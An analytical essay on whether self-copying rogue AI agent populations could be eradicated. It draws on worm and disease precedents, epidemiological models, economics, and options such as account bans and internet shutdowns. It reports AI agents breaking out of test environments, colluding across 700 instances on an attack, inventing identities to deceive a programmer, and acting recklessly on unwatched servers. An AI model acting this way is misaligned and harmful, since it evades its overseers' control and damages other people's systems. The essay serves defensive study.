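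At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own Mythos 5 model and an internal research model had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's September review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases it covered.

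Critics dispute what these incidents show about AI. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents did what their training rewarded and that the security around them was "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne considers the Hugging Face attack a case of negligence. Both may be right about the cause, but lax security is common outside laboratories too, and the botnets of routers and TV boxes depend on it.

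The incidents fall well short of a self-sustaining population. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of a test environment, which have both happened, from full escape, which was still hypothetical in October. An agent that breaks out of a test environment may still be running on its developer's computers, in which case the developer can stop it by turning them off. After a full escape, the agent would be running somewhere its developer doesn't control.

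In *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, Perrigo (2026) takes the Hugging Face attack as a sign that an escape could happen soon. The comparison is useful partly because most species that people carry to a new place never establish themselves there. A single escaped copy could likewise die out by chance, even with an R0 above 1.

In a September 2026 essay that called on the industry to slow down, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, or between March and September 2027. Ortutay reports that he also described a botnet of AI agents that could cause billions of dollars in damage.

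Thickstun's doubts are mainly about the most capable models taking over the internet. A population of copies could persist on a few thousand neglected machines without coming close to that. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes something closer to such a population, in which some agents find niches online and run on other people's infrastructure. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems, and botnets have occupied such niches for years.

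A small rogue population might already exist without anyone knowing, just as polio can circulate for months before it paralyses anyone. But today's models would probably be hard to hide for long, because they need a lot of memory and processing power, and machines that split a copy between them have to exchange data constantly.

### Survival against defenders

The experiments measured how well agents make new copies, but they say little about how quickly defenders would remove them:

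| Test | Copying onto a machine | Spreading onwards | Computing power | Surviving removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, 2025 | Separate tasks | Separate tasks | Separate tasks, with good results | Tasks on keeping access, with poor results |
| Palisade Research, May 2026 | Whole process | Copies made further copies | Taken from target machines | Not measured |
| Guan and colleagues, June 2026 | Whole process | Up to seven generations | Taken from captured GPUs | Runs of seven days, not months |
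| Zhou and Freeman, October 2026 | Eight of nine hardware types | Eight simulated devices | A separate test on 15 TV boxes | Not measured |

The missing figure could decide the outcome. If copies appear and disappear at constant rates, then:

R = time for half the copies to disappear / time for the copies to double if none disappear

Suppose a replicator on household devices doubles every four days when nobody interferes. The median Mozi infection lasts about ten hours. If AI copies disappeared as quickly, R would be 10/96, or about 0.1, and the outbreak would soon end. If half of them lasted 40 days or more, R would be at least 10 while plenty of devices remained to infect. Anthropic's four-day doubling time is therefore compatible with both rapid extinction and rapid growth.

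An experiment to settle this would have to run for months, with defenders who look for copies, clean machines and install updates. Researchers can't responsibly run it on the open internet. A closed network is safer, but it may be so small that a worm dies out there even though it would persist indefinitely on the internet. With an R0 of 1.5 and hosts that can be reinfected, the extinction-time formula gives an average survival of only about 28 recovery periods on a network of 33 machines, compared with about 2,000 on a network of 100.

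Laboratory defenders might also be more effective than real ones, because they would know that a worm was present and have nothing else to do. Most owners of infected routers and TV boxes don't know about the infection and aren't looking for it. A realistic test would have to include machines that nobody maintains, since Conficker has lasted longest on those.

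## Would a rogue AI population be harder to eradicate than a worm or a germ?

How long a rogue AI copy survives depends largely on what it runs on, because that determines who can remove it. An agent could rent a commercial model through an account, run an open-weight model on a rented or stolen server, or run a small model on household devices. The table compares these three designs with smallpox and Conficker:

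| Replicator | Visibility | Reservoir | Tool that works on every host | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | A distinctive rash | None in nature, only laboratory stocks | One vaccine | Nearly every government |
| Conficker | Clear in sinkhole logs, but not to most owners | Forgotten or offline machines, USB sticks | An update and a removal tool, if owners install them | Millions of owners |
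| Agents on commercial accounts | The AI company sees all their requests, among many similar ones | Small text files, useless without a model | Closing the account | A few AI companies |
| Open weights on servers | Large bills and heavy processor use | Downloaded weights | None | Cloud companies, server owners, police in many countries |
| Small models on household devices | Owners rarely notice, internet providers sometimes can | Downloaded weights, devices that never get updates | None | Owners, manufacturers, internet providers |

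Agents on commercial accounts would probably be easier to eradicate than Conficker, while the other two designs could be harder. The visibility column is the least certain, because smallpox searchers knew which rash to look for, but nobody has yet had to search for a rogue AI population. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting uncontrolled AI agents from public information, treats them as a new kind of threat actor. Analysts may not understand the agents' goals, and the agents may change tactics faster than people can respond.

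### Agents that rent a commercial model

Two agents that use the same commercial model differ mainly in a few text files, which hold each agent's instructions, personality and notes. In OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents, these files total about 50 kilobytes. The weights of a large model can take up a terabyte, 20 million times as much. An agent can therefore copy itself without stealing any weights, by putting its files on another server and paying an AI company to run the model. In early 2026, AI safety researchers began calling such agents "personality self-replicators".

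Those who took the idea of rogue AI populations seriously mostly expected harm like that from computer viruses, such as fraud and wasted computing power. They thought evolution could make the agents hard to remove. When agents edit their files, their copies come to differ, and the versions that spread best become more common. An agent can also improve its files deliberately, which a germ can't do with its genes.

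Others objected that the best models are expensive to run. They also said that many websites try to stop automated programs from opening accounts, and that an agent's failed attempts would give defenders some warning. One person who used an OpenClaw agent for research found that it would hardly do anything without asking permission.

The most important objection for eradication is that only a few companies then offered models good enough for long tasks. If those companies refuse to serve an agent, all its copies stop working, wherever their files are stored. Conficker's opponents had no comparable way to disable every copy. AI companies have already cut off human users this way. In September 2025, Anthropic found a hacking campaign that ran on its Claude models, and it banned the accounts within roughly ten days.

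The difficulty is telling rogue agents from legitimate ones. Suppose a company serves 10 million agents, of which 1,000 are rogue, and its detector catches 99% of the rogue ones but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The detector would flag 990 rogue agents and about 10,000 legitimate ones. The company could hardly shut down every flagged agent automatically, so it would need a second check, and the rogue agents would keep running in the meantime.

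Closing accounts also stops working once agents can run without a commercial model, so AI companies can probably eradicate account-dependent agents only until those agents can switch to an open-weight model. In early 2026 open-weight models seemed too weak to replace commercial ones, though one participant in the discussion expected them to catch up within six to nine months. By June the worm that Guan and colleagues built was running on an open-weight model and needed no account.

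### Weights that nobody can recall

When a company releases a model's weights, people around the world download copies that the company can't delete. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, argues that by the time a rogue AI appeared, its weights would be "torrented and undeletable", meaning people would already be sharing them directly with one another. Even if defenders shut down every running copy, someone could start the model again. Segerie thinks such an AI might become like an endemic virus, since it would need to survive in only one place to spread again.

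That argument combines endemic persistence with reseeding. Stored weights don't run or copy themselves, so a file on a disk is more like a vial of smallpox in a freezer than a patient. Defenders could in principle end every active infection while the weights remained, but they would have to keep their control measures in place. Under the Dahlem definition, they would therefore have achieved at most the elimination of infections, not the eradication of the replicator.

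Countries could stop vaccinating against smallpox even though stocks of the virus and its published genome remained. Restarting smallpox takes a laboratory, considerable skill and material that governments try to control, whereas restarting an open-weight model takes a computer. A rogue population also needs a harness, the software that makes the model copy itself. Guan and colleagues have kept theirs from the public and are setting up a process to vet researchers who ask for access. This helps for now, but other people can write their own harness because it is ordinary software.

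Open weights also help defenders, who can download them too. Once investigators know which model a population runs on, they can look for the model's weaknesses on their own computers, much as researchers used Conficker's code to work out its future domains. An input that reliably confuses the model might work against every copy. Nobody has shown that such an input would stop a capable agent outside a laboratory, and agents that switched to another model might escape the weakness.

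### Rogue cells as an insurgency

In the debate that followed Segerie's essay, one participant compared a rogue AI population to an insurgency. The population might operate as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own computers and security, so that finding one wouldn't expose the rest. Governments have often failed to eliminate insurgent groups and hacker networks, even at great expense, and the participant thought that AI systems of roughly human ability could be just as hard to shut down. But the participant didn't expect such a population to control even 5% of the world's graphics processors (GPUs), and thought it would need much greater abilities or resources to take over.

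Separation into independent cells can save a rogue AI population from a single police operation, but to survive years of pressure, the population also has to replace the cells it loses. Suppose there are 100 cells, and defenders have a 95% chance of finding each one each year. They would find about 95 in the first year, but the chance that they find all 100 is only 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰). If the surviving cells don't create new ones, the chance that none is left rises to 78% after two years and 99% after three.

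Critics replied that replacing them would be difficult. The more work a population does, the easier it is to detect. They accepted that AI agents might make money through crime, but thought governments could more easily stop them from spending the money on computing power. Defenders of the insurgency argument answered that GPUs are already spread around the world, in homes and offices as well as data centres, and that some countries would probably have looser rules than others.

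Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends on the size of the model. One participant estimated that a very large model might need 8 to 12 servers with eight GPUs each. At $1 an hour per GPU, Segerie's example price, running one copy on ten such servers would cost about $700,000 a year. Few customers spend that much, and suppliers could check those who do. A model that fits on one GPU would cost less than $9,000 a year to run, and checking every customer who spends that amount would be much harder.

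The comparison with insurgents also leaves out the people who shelter insurgents. Corrupt officials or militias might protect a rogue AI population by hosting its computers for a share of the income, much as armed groups in Myanmar already profit from sheltering online scam centres. But an AI would have to win the trust of people who could seize its computers at any time, so this seems less likely than survival on neglected machines.

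### Whether copies can pay for themselves

Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, complains that people who fear self-copying AI rarely consider the economics or what limited earlier self-copying programs. Segerie does consider the economics, and treats an AI's ability to earn $1 an hour without interruption as the condition for exponential growth. But an agent that earns only what its GPU costs can't pay for a copy.

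Suppose a GPU costs $24 a day and starting a new copy takes $720, a month's rent in advance. An agent that earns $30 a day saves $6 and can pay for a new copy after 120 days. Copies must therefore last more than 120 days on average for R to exceed 1. If the agent earns $48 a day, the threshold falls to 30 days. Earnings would probably fall as the population grew, because copies that do the same work or run the same fraud compete. Segerie also expects the number of copies to level off.

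Running on stolen computing power, as Guan and colleagues' worm did, avoids the need to rent hardware. But the hardware's owner still pays for the electricity and loses the use of the processor, and so has a reason to investigate. *Adaptive agentic worms are here*, a 2026 post about this worm on the forum LessWrong, points out that it uses a lot of computing power and that copies without their own model also generate heavy network traffic. An office computer could run Conficker for years without its owner noticing, but an owner is much more likely to notice when a GPU suddenly has no capacity left for their own work.

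Some experts doubt that this will be enough. Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, expects that soon nobody will be able to shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy its weights to thousands of computers, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, objected that the test environments were often "like soft jelly". A commenter on the LessWrong post put the chance that AI worms appear outside laboratories at 20% by the end of 2026 and 80% by the end of 2027. These are one person's guesses about when such worms will appear, not how long they would last.

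### How fast defenders would have to clean household devices

Small models on household devices avoid most of these costs, since each owner pays for a little electricity and probably won't notice. To get rid of them, defenders would have to remove copies faster than the models spread.

Suppose the number of copies doubles every five days when hardly any devices are infected and nobody removes them. The spreading rate β is then ln 2 / 5, or 0.139 a day. If defenders and owners remove copies at a rate γ, the SIS model gives a steady infected share of:

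infected share = 1 − γ/β

The population dies out if γ is greater than β, which means that copies last less than about 7 days on average (1/0.139). Slower removal has these results:

| Removal rate per day | Average life of a copy | R0 | Vulnerable devices infected in the steady state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 days | 0.7 | None |
| 0.1 | 10 days | 1.4 | 28% |
| 0.05 | 20 days | 2.8 | 64% |
| 0.0046 (Conficker's version C in 2009) | 7 months | 30 | 97% |
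| 0.0013 (Conficker's median decline) | 2 years | 108 | 99% |

Version C couldn't infect new machines, so its decline is the better guide to how fast owners removed Conficker, but using it gives almost the same result. If people removed AI copies no faster than they removed Conficker, nearly every vulnerable device would be infected.

The calculation assumes that all vulnerable devices are equally easy to reach, that a cleaned device can be reinfected immediately, and that the removal rate stays constant. The last assumption is probably too pessimistic. If a large share of the world's TV boxes were running an AI worm, internet providers and governments would do much more than they did about Conficker. Their effort might fade as the number of infected devices fell, as it did in some malaria programmes. The calculated share also refers only to vulnerable devices, which may be a small fraction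 of those in use.

Closing the security hole on cleaned devices greatly reduces the number infected. Suppose there are a million vulnerable devices, copies last ten days, and every cleaned device gets an update that protects it until the owner replaces it five years later. The formula for fading immunity, used earlier for COVID-19, then gives about 1,500 infected devices at any time, compared with about 279,000 without the updates.

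Updates protect devices for less time if the AI can look for new flaws, as Guan and colleagues' worm did. If an update kept the AI out for six months on average before it found another way in, about 15,000 of the million devices would be infected. That is ten times as many as with lasting protection, but far fewer than with no updates.

Defenders can also reduce the number of devices each copy can reach. Guan and colleagues recommend isolating parts of a network and checking that every connection is authorised. They also suggest adapting their worm to find and fix vulnerabilities before an attacker uses them. A company can do this on its own network, but households would need help from manufacturers or internet providers, and many cheap devices never get updates.

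### Old models and stronger defenders

A rogue population would have trouble keeping up with AI companies. It is unlikely to get enough computing power to train a leading model, so it would have to steal a new one or wait for someone to release one. Meanwhile, defenders could use the latest models to find and fix flaws, and would have far more computing power to run them.

Better AI models help defenders most where they can act on what they find. A better model can write an update in minutes, but it can't make the owner of a ten-year-old router install it, and the manufacturer may no longer exist. An outdated AI could survive on outdated devices for much the same reason that Conficker survives on computers without a 2008 security update. Competition with modern AI systems would drive it off well-run servers long before it disappeared from neglected hardware.

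The agents could also lose their tendency to copy themselves. Those that edit their own instructions may drift towards other goals and stop spreading. Selection works against this, because the copies that keep spreading make up a growing share of the population. But a few harmful changes could, by chance, wipe out a small population. The original developer might also be able to regain control or use a built-in off switch, as someone did with Mozi, although defenders can't count on having one.

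Rogue agents could plausibly become something like cockroaches in a city. They would overrun badly protected computers, and constant removal would keep their numbers down without ending the infestation. Some researchers who expect highly autonomous hacking agents within a few years think this is likely if such agents escape and defenders respond effectively. They doubt the agents could persist even at this level if little spare computing power is available or if other AI agents take it first.

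If AI systems learned to improve continually without costly training, a rogue population might keep up with its opponents, or at least stop falling further behind. But AI companies could use the same discovery with far more computing power, which should keep them ahead unless safety checks slowed them much more than they slowed the rogue agents.

### Measures of last resort

Governments would first have to establish that AI agents were responsible for an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack. They learned only in the second round, set a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through digital infrastructure worldwide. Identifying the attacker became a key issue because other countries' responses depended on it.

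If the agents are in a known data centre, the authorities can cut its power or network connection, which stops every copy there and is cheaper than the alternatives. In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers the much harder case of an AI that has spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe. He examines three measures that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

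A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. A single explosion affects more than a million square kilometres, but the pulse is close to full strength over only about 100,000. Vermeer calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. Even then, a metal-sided building without windows would weaken the pulse tenfold, and data centres might be fairly well shielded. The explosions could do more damage to the power grids that people depend on than to the AI. Other nuclear powers would probably see the explosions as an attack on them and might retaliate, which could lead to nuclear war. Stored copies of the AI's weights might well survive such a war.

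One way to shut down the internet would be for the largest network operators to stop telling other networks how to reach them. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and nearly all would have to act together. Another way would be to shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numbers. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them are headquartered in the United States, so Vermeer considers this the more practical option. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but the connections would still work, and software doesn't always need names to use them.

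Physically disconnecting the internet would be more thorough, but Vermeer thinks it is impossible to do completely. The world has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks connect, over 600 active or planned undersea cables, and many private and satellite links. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but it would also disrupt payments, hospitals, power companies and food delivery.

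Any of these shutdowns would contain the AI without eradicating it. Copies on disconnected machines could keep running, as Conficker does in factories without an internet connection, and could spread again once the network returned. Defenders would also have to organise the cleanup without the internet, which they normally use to share information and distribute updates. A shutdown would therefore mainly give defenders more time, which would help only if they had some other way to find and remove the copies.

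**AI against AI.** Vermeer's third option is to release software that spreads as the rogue AI does. One version, called digital vermin, would use up the computing power that the AI needs. Another would hunt for the AI's copies and delete them. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than the other two options. Among all these options, only the hunting version aims directly at removing every copy. It would also have more computing power, because it could use whole data centres while the rogue AI could use only what it stole.

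AIs that hunt rogue AIs don't yet exist, and they would have to break into other people's machines to work. Welchia, the worm that removed Blaster in 2003, overloaded networks even though its author meant it to help. A hunting AI would be far more capable than Welchia and could escape control. Strict limits would make it safer but might leave it too weak to beat a rogue AI that has none. Governments might refuse to allow it on their networks, since only ten countries went through with the much less aggressive cleanup of the PlugX malware.

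Vermeer concludes that no existing technical tool can reliably counter an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should put prevention first and plan joint responses in advance. The study assumes an AI so dangerous that enormous damage might be acceptable to stop it. Few governments would shut down the internet to remove a population that did about as much harm as an ordinary botnet. Defenders would instead have to close accounts, seize servers and repair devices, probably indefinitely.

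## How much would a permanent low-level AI population matter?

If defenders had to keep closing accounts and repairing devices indefinitely, the rogue population might be a tolerable nuisance or a standing danger. People who study rogue AI disagree about which, partly because they use the term for very different events. Sourbut lists four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape, and infiltrating an organisation as an insider. The last two were still hypothetical in October 2026. Sourbut worries that people who lump these types together will overreact to some and underreact to others.

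A lasting population would require a full escape, and its copies would then have to keep breaking into machines or paying for them. Ordinary break-ins are therefore a fair guide to the harm such a population might do at first, but a poor guide to how it would change over the years.

### The case for living with it

Cybercrime costs trillions of dollars a year, but Sourbut calls it "largely manageable" because much of defence consists of finding flaws as soon as attackers do and fixing them. Sourbut is judging break-ins, not full escape, but people who would tolerate a small rogue population extend the judgement to it. They argue that copies that survive by exploiting the same flaws would add a little to what cybercrime already costs.

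Endemic disease is not reassuring enough to support this argument. Tuberculosis is under control in the technical sense, but it still kills more than a million people a year. Societies tolerate it because they have no affordable way to end it, so the level they tolerate can still be high.

A better argument that such a population would matter little is that it would lack computing power. Even two million hijacked TV boxes would match only about 40 data-centre chips, so the population could hardly out-think its opponents. It could still do a lot of damage, because damage depends more on what the machines can reach than on how much they can compute. The Sality botnet lost nearly all its machines over the years, yet it apparently stole a fortune in cryptocurrency for its operator.

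Some participants in the early 2026 debate about self-copying agents saw an advantage in clumsy early replicators, because they would alarm people and give defenders practice before capable ones arrived. The incidents that summer were a partial test of this idea. In *Going rogue*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the attack on Hugging Face the clearest warning shot so far.

People could easily have underestimated the warning from an incident investigated by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), which objects that the word "rogue" misleadingly humanises software, summarises the investigation. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and 700 of them worked together on an attack. On one message board, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Ajeya Cotra,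 one of the investigators, had expected to find that a few agents had got out.

Techdirt also reports that OpenAI seems to have known about its agents' use of a public wiki for months before the episode became public. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent invented several human identities to persuade a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code. The agent's use of the anonymity network Tor, rather than the deception, first set off the institute's alarm.

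Early failures can prompt better defences, but only if someone notices them and tells others. A population that had survived for years would consist largely of copies nobody had noticed, and most of the warnings would come from copies that failed.

### The case against

Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) take a much darker view of the same summer in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an essay on the first anniversary of the book of that name. They date the first breakouts inside OpenAI to May and the attacks on other companies to July, and they repeat the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of several AI "civilizations" that started, were wiped out and started again. If that description is right, this was a small example of reseeding. Clearing out one group of agents didn't prevent the next, presumably because the company kept running similar agents on similar tasks.

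*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a scenario exercise in Washington whose players included well-known AI thinkers and former officials. An AI went rogue so conspicuously that the players shut down servers all over the world. The shutdown took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. Most of the players agreed that they had lost, because the AI would probably find a way to regain power.

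An exercise like this records what the players believe, and they had assumed that the AI was far more intelligent than people and could run on a few computers. AIs surviving on household devices would instead be limited to small models. But small models keep improving, so this limit protects people less each year.

The main reason to think a rogue AI population would differ from the older cases is that it could improve over time. Conficker can't do anything today that it couldn't do in 2009. Import AI describes the worm built by Guan and colleagues as open weights plus a well-designed harness, and a surviving copy could replace its weights by downloading a newer file. Each new open-weight model might therefore upgrade every surviving copy, without the population having to do any training.

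A hidden population probably couldn't always run the best open-weight model, because the largest ones cost too much to run, but it would still gain from better small models.

Surviving agents might also save money. In the earlier example, an agent had $6 a day left after paying for its chip. A thousand such agents that spent nothing on new copies would save about $2.2 million a year, enough to run roughly three copies of a very large model. That is too little to gain world power, and police could seize the money if they found it. But the population could become more dangerous without growing, and people tracking only the number of infected machines would miss the change.

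Defences will improve as well, though probably least on the neglected devices where survivors are likely to be.

### What ending it would be worth

Public health has had a similar argument for decades. *Control and Eradication*, by Miller, Barrett and Henderson, quotes a warning that extreme views for and against eradication had harmed public health practice. *Eradication versus control*, by the economist Scott Barrett, sets out a way to choose between control and eradication. Control has a cost every year, while eradication is a large one-time investment that pays a dividend forever, mainly because people can stop vaccinating.

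To compare the two, economists discount future money, which means that they count a dollar next year as worth slightly less than a dollar now. At a discount rate r, a saving of A dollars every year for ever is worth A/r today. Barrett puts the benefit of smallpox eradication at about $1.35 billion a year and its extra cost at about $100 million. At a 3% discount rate:

value of the savings = $1.35 billion / 0.03 = $45 billion

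benefit–cost ratio = $45 billion / $0.1 billion = 450

The United States alone saved about $150 million a year, worth $5 billion today. If it had paid the whole $100 million itself, it would have got back 50 times that amount.

The $100 million excludes what the affected countries spent themselves. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, which draws lessons for malaria from the smallpox campaign, quotes Henderson's view that most of those countries spent little more than they had already been spending on control. If so, Barrett is right to leave their spending out. Including it, for a total of $300 million, would still give a ratio of 150.

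Even so, the campaign struggled to raise money, as *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) emphasises. Each rich country could hope that another would pay. And within each country, the savings were spread so thinly that nobody had a strong reason to lobby for them.

The size of the dividend is much less certain for a rogue AI population. Defenders would still have to install security updates, because human criminals use the same flaws, and watch for the AI, because other people would still have its weights. The yearly saving A would therefore include only the harm the population had been doing and the cost of any measures aimed at it alone.

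The saving would also end if someone restarted the population. If the chance of this is h per year, the value of removing it falls from A/r to A/(r + h). At a 3% discount rate, this gives:

| Average time until it returns | Value of removing it, in years of avoided cost |
|---|---|
| Never | 33 |
| 50 years | 20 |
| 10 years | 8 |
| 2 years | 1.9 |
| 6 months | 0.5 |

If an AI population came back every two years, removing it would be worthwhile only if each removal cost less than about two years of the harm it caused. Smallpox, by contrast, has not returned in more than four decades. For AI, nobody knows the annual harm, the cost of removal, the chance that removal would succeed or how soon the population would return, so a ratio like Barrett's would be guesswork.

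Barrett and Hoel (2007) conclude in *Optimal Disease Eradication* that if eradication is feasible, the best policy is either a low vaccination rate or eradication, and never a high vaccination rate for ever. A country that already vaccinates almost enough people to end a disease can vaccinate slightly more people and then stop paying for vaccination. This reasoning may apply to AI agents that depend on a few companies' models, but it doesn't apply to agents that run on open weights. No small extra effort against those agents would let defenders stop, so strict permanent control may be the best policy.

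### The weakest participant

Whether a disease can be eradicated depends on the place with the least favourable conditions. When Barrett wrote in 2004, that place for polio may have been Kano state in Nigeria, and no amount of extra vaccination in Europe could have made up for a failure there.

When one country controls a disease better, its neighbours import fewer cases and have less reason to control it themselves, so the world as a whole does too little. Eradication can give countries a stronger incentive. If each country gains from eliminating the disease once all the others have done so, governments need only be confident that the rest will finish. But sometimes the last country would lose by eliminating the disease, even though the world as a whole would gain, and someone then has to pay or compel that country. This is why Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, concludes that eradication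 generally requires strong international institutions.

A rogue AI population on household devices would probably be the harder case. The country with the last infected TV boxes would have to organise the cleanup, even though most of the victims might live elsewhere. Smallpox is a hopeful precedent, because rich countries had reason to pay for eradication in poor ones. But when Sekoia offered countries a tool to clean up PlugX, few used it.

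Barrett also argues that eradicating a disease, such as SARS, may be worth the cost when it has only just emerged but not later, because an early campaign has to vaccinate fewer people. The first established AI population would likewise be easiest to remove while it was small and its copies were similar. Defenders who treated it as a useful early warning and used it for practice could miss that chance.

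### Whether survivors grow milder

Many people expect a germ that stays around to become less harmful, which would make permanent survival easier to accept. Around 1900 the American pathologist Theobald Smith argued that a germ gains nothing by killing its host. Kun, Hubai and colleagues (2023), in *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?*, express the idea with the reproduction number:

R0 ∝ β / (γ + δ)

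As before, β is the spreading rate and γ is the recovery rate, while δ is the extra death rate that the infection causes. If the three are independent, a strain with a lower δ always spreads better, so evolution should drive δ towards zero.

Myxoma virus in Australia is the standard example. The virus causes little illness in its natural hosts in the Americas but is deadly to European rabbits, which had become a serious pest. Scientists released it in 1950, and within a few months it had killed tens or perhaps hundreds of millions of rabbits. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues, 2022) reports that the original strain killed 99.8% of laboratory rabbits. Most strains that researchers collected between 1951 and 1980 killed 60–95%.

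The virus had become milder, but it was still extremely dangerous. The usual explanation is a trade-off between spreading quickly and keeping the host alive. Mosquitoes and fleas pick up the virus from a rabbit's skin, so a strain must produce plenty of virus there and leave the rabbit alive long enough to be bitten. Suppose a severe strain infects one new rabbit a day for 5 days before its host dies, for a total of 5. A moderate strain might infect 0.8 a day for 15 days, for a total of 12. A very mild strain that the immune system soon clears might infect 0.3 a day for 8 days, or about 2 in total. The moderate strain infects the most rabbits, and *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, a review of the virus's evolution, describes a similar outcome in Australia.

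Myxomatosis also seemed milder because the rabbits had become more resistant to it. Cooke, Taggart and Patel (2023), in *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*, found that resistance rose quickly in the 1950s, levelled off for a decade or more, and rose again after the arrival of European rabbit fleas, which also spread the virus. By 1961 the original strain killed only 71% of wild rabbits from one district in Victoria.

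The virus then became more dangerous again, at least to rabbits without that resistance. Some strains from the 1990s killed laboratory rabbits faster than the original had, by making their immune systems collapse. When Kerr and colleagues tested five more recent strains on susceptible rabbits, three killed every animal within 13 days, while another left five of six alive on day 19. The researchers warn against comparing these results directly with the old ones because the disease has changed. They interpret the new form as an adaptation to resistant wild rabbits. Cooke and colleagues, however, doubt that the virus and the rabbits have been in a strict arms race, because resistance rose in bursts.

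Other diseases don't follow a single pattern either. Kun and colleagues report that HIV became less virulent in Uganda, stayed the same in Switzerland and became more virulent in the Netherlands, and that smallpox grew deadlier over the centuries. Marek's disease, a virus of chickens, became more lethal after farmers began using a vaccine that prevents illness but not transmission. Severe strains no longer killed vaccinated birds, so severity did little to limit their spread. *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses* notes that experiments have not confirmed that diseases always become milder. Even the trade-off theory has weak support, because the evidence that deadlier strains spread better comes from just nine studies and isn't statistically significant.

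**Malware and AI agents.** Something like the trade-off applies to malware. Witty destroyed its hosts and soon disappeared, while Conficker barely disturbed them and is still around. But a worm that does little damage to its host may do a lot of harm to everyone else. The owner of an infected camera may notice nothing while the camera helps bring down a hospital's website. Selection favours malware that owners don't notice, but it doesn't limit the harm to other people.

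The timing of harm also matters. Kun and colleagues point out that damage to a host does not reduce a germ's spread if it comes after the host has stopped transmitting the germ. A program can likewise spread quietly for a year and do its damage on one day. Germs evolve such timing through mutation and selection, but a programmer can write it into the code. An AI agent might also plan it, or behave recklessly only on servers that are not closely watched.

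The later history of myxoma suggests that AI copies that survived years of pressure from good defences might be much more effective against systems that never had any. Defences could also repeat the mistake made with Marek's disease, which was to suppress the symptoms without stopping the infection. For example, if an internet provider blocks the attacks from an infected device but leaves the infection in place, the owner has no trouble and so no reason to clean the device.

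### When a low level stops being safe

A small population can become a large one if its copies start to spread faster than people remove them. The change can be abrupt when R0 is only slightly above 1. In the SIS model, an R0 of 1.1 keeps 9% of vulnerable hosts infected. If a better AI model doubled the spreading rate, R0 would be 2.2 and the share would rise to 55%. A rising count of copies is a late sign of growth. Defenders would learn more from which AI model the copies run on, how soon they adopt a new one, and whether they have begun to infect new kinds of machine.

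Attackers could also take over a population that had done little harm by itself, as Turla did with Andromeda's old infections. AI agents may be easier to take over than Sality, which accepted commands only from its maker. Agents read outside text as part of their work, and a stranger might hide instructions in it. Defenders could test this on captured copies. Signs of a takeover would include criminals offering access to the infected machines, or the same addresses appearing in the logs of a more dangerous botnet.

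The remaining danger is that people stop doing the work that keeps the level low, as some malaria programmes did. How much time they would have to notice the growth depends on how long copies had been lasting. If removal suddenly stopped, a population that had been steady would at first double in about 0.7 times a copy's previous average life. That is about 17 months if copies had been lasting two years, or a week if they had been lasting ten days. A steady count of short-lived copies is therefore a sign that defenders are removing copies quickly and that the population would grow rapidly during even a brief lapse.

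Defenders could measure this by recording the age of the copies they remove, how long owners take to install updates, and how much of each network anyone has searched. They would have to keep doing so even when nothing seemed wrong. In Australia, researchers largely stopped testing wild rabbits' resistance to myxoma in the 1990s, partly because attention had shifted to a newer rabbit virus. Cooke and colleagues found no estimates of resistance from the following three decades, and they want testing to resume to find out how well myxoma still works.
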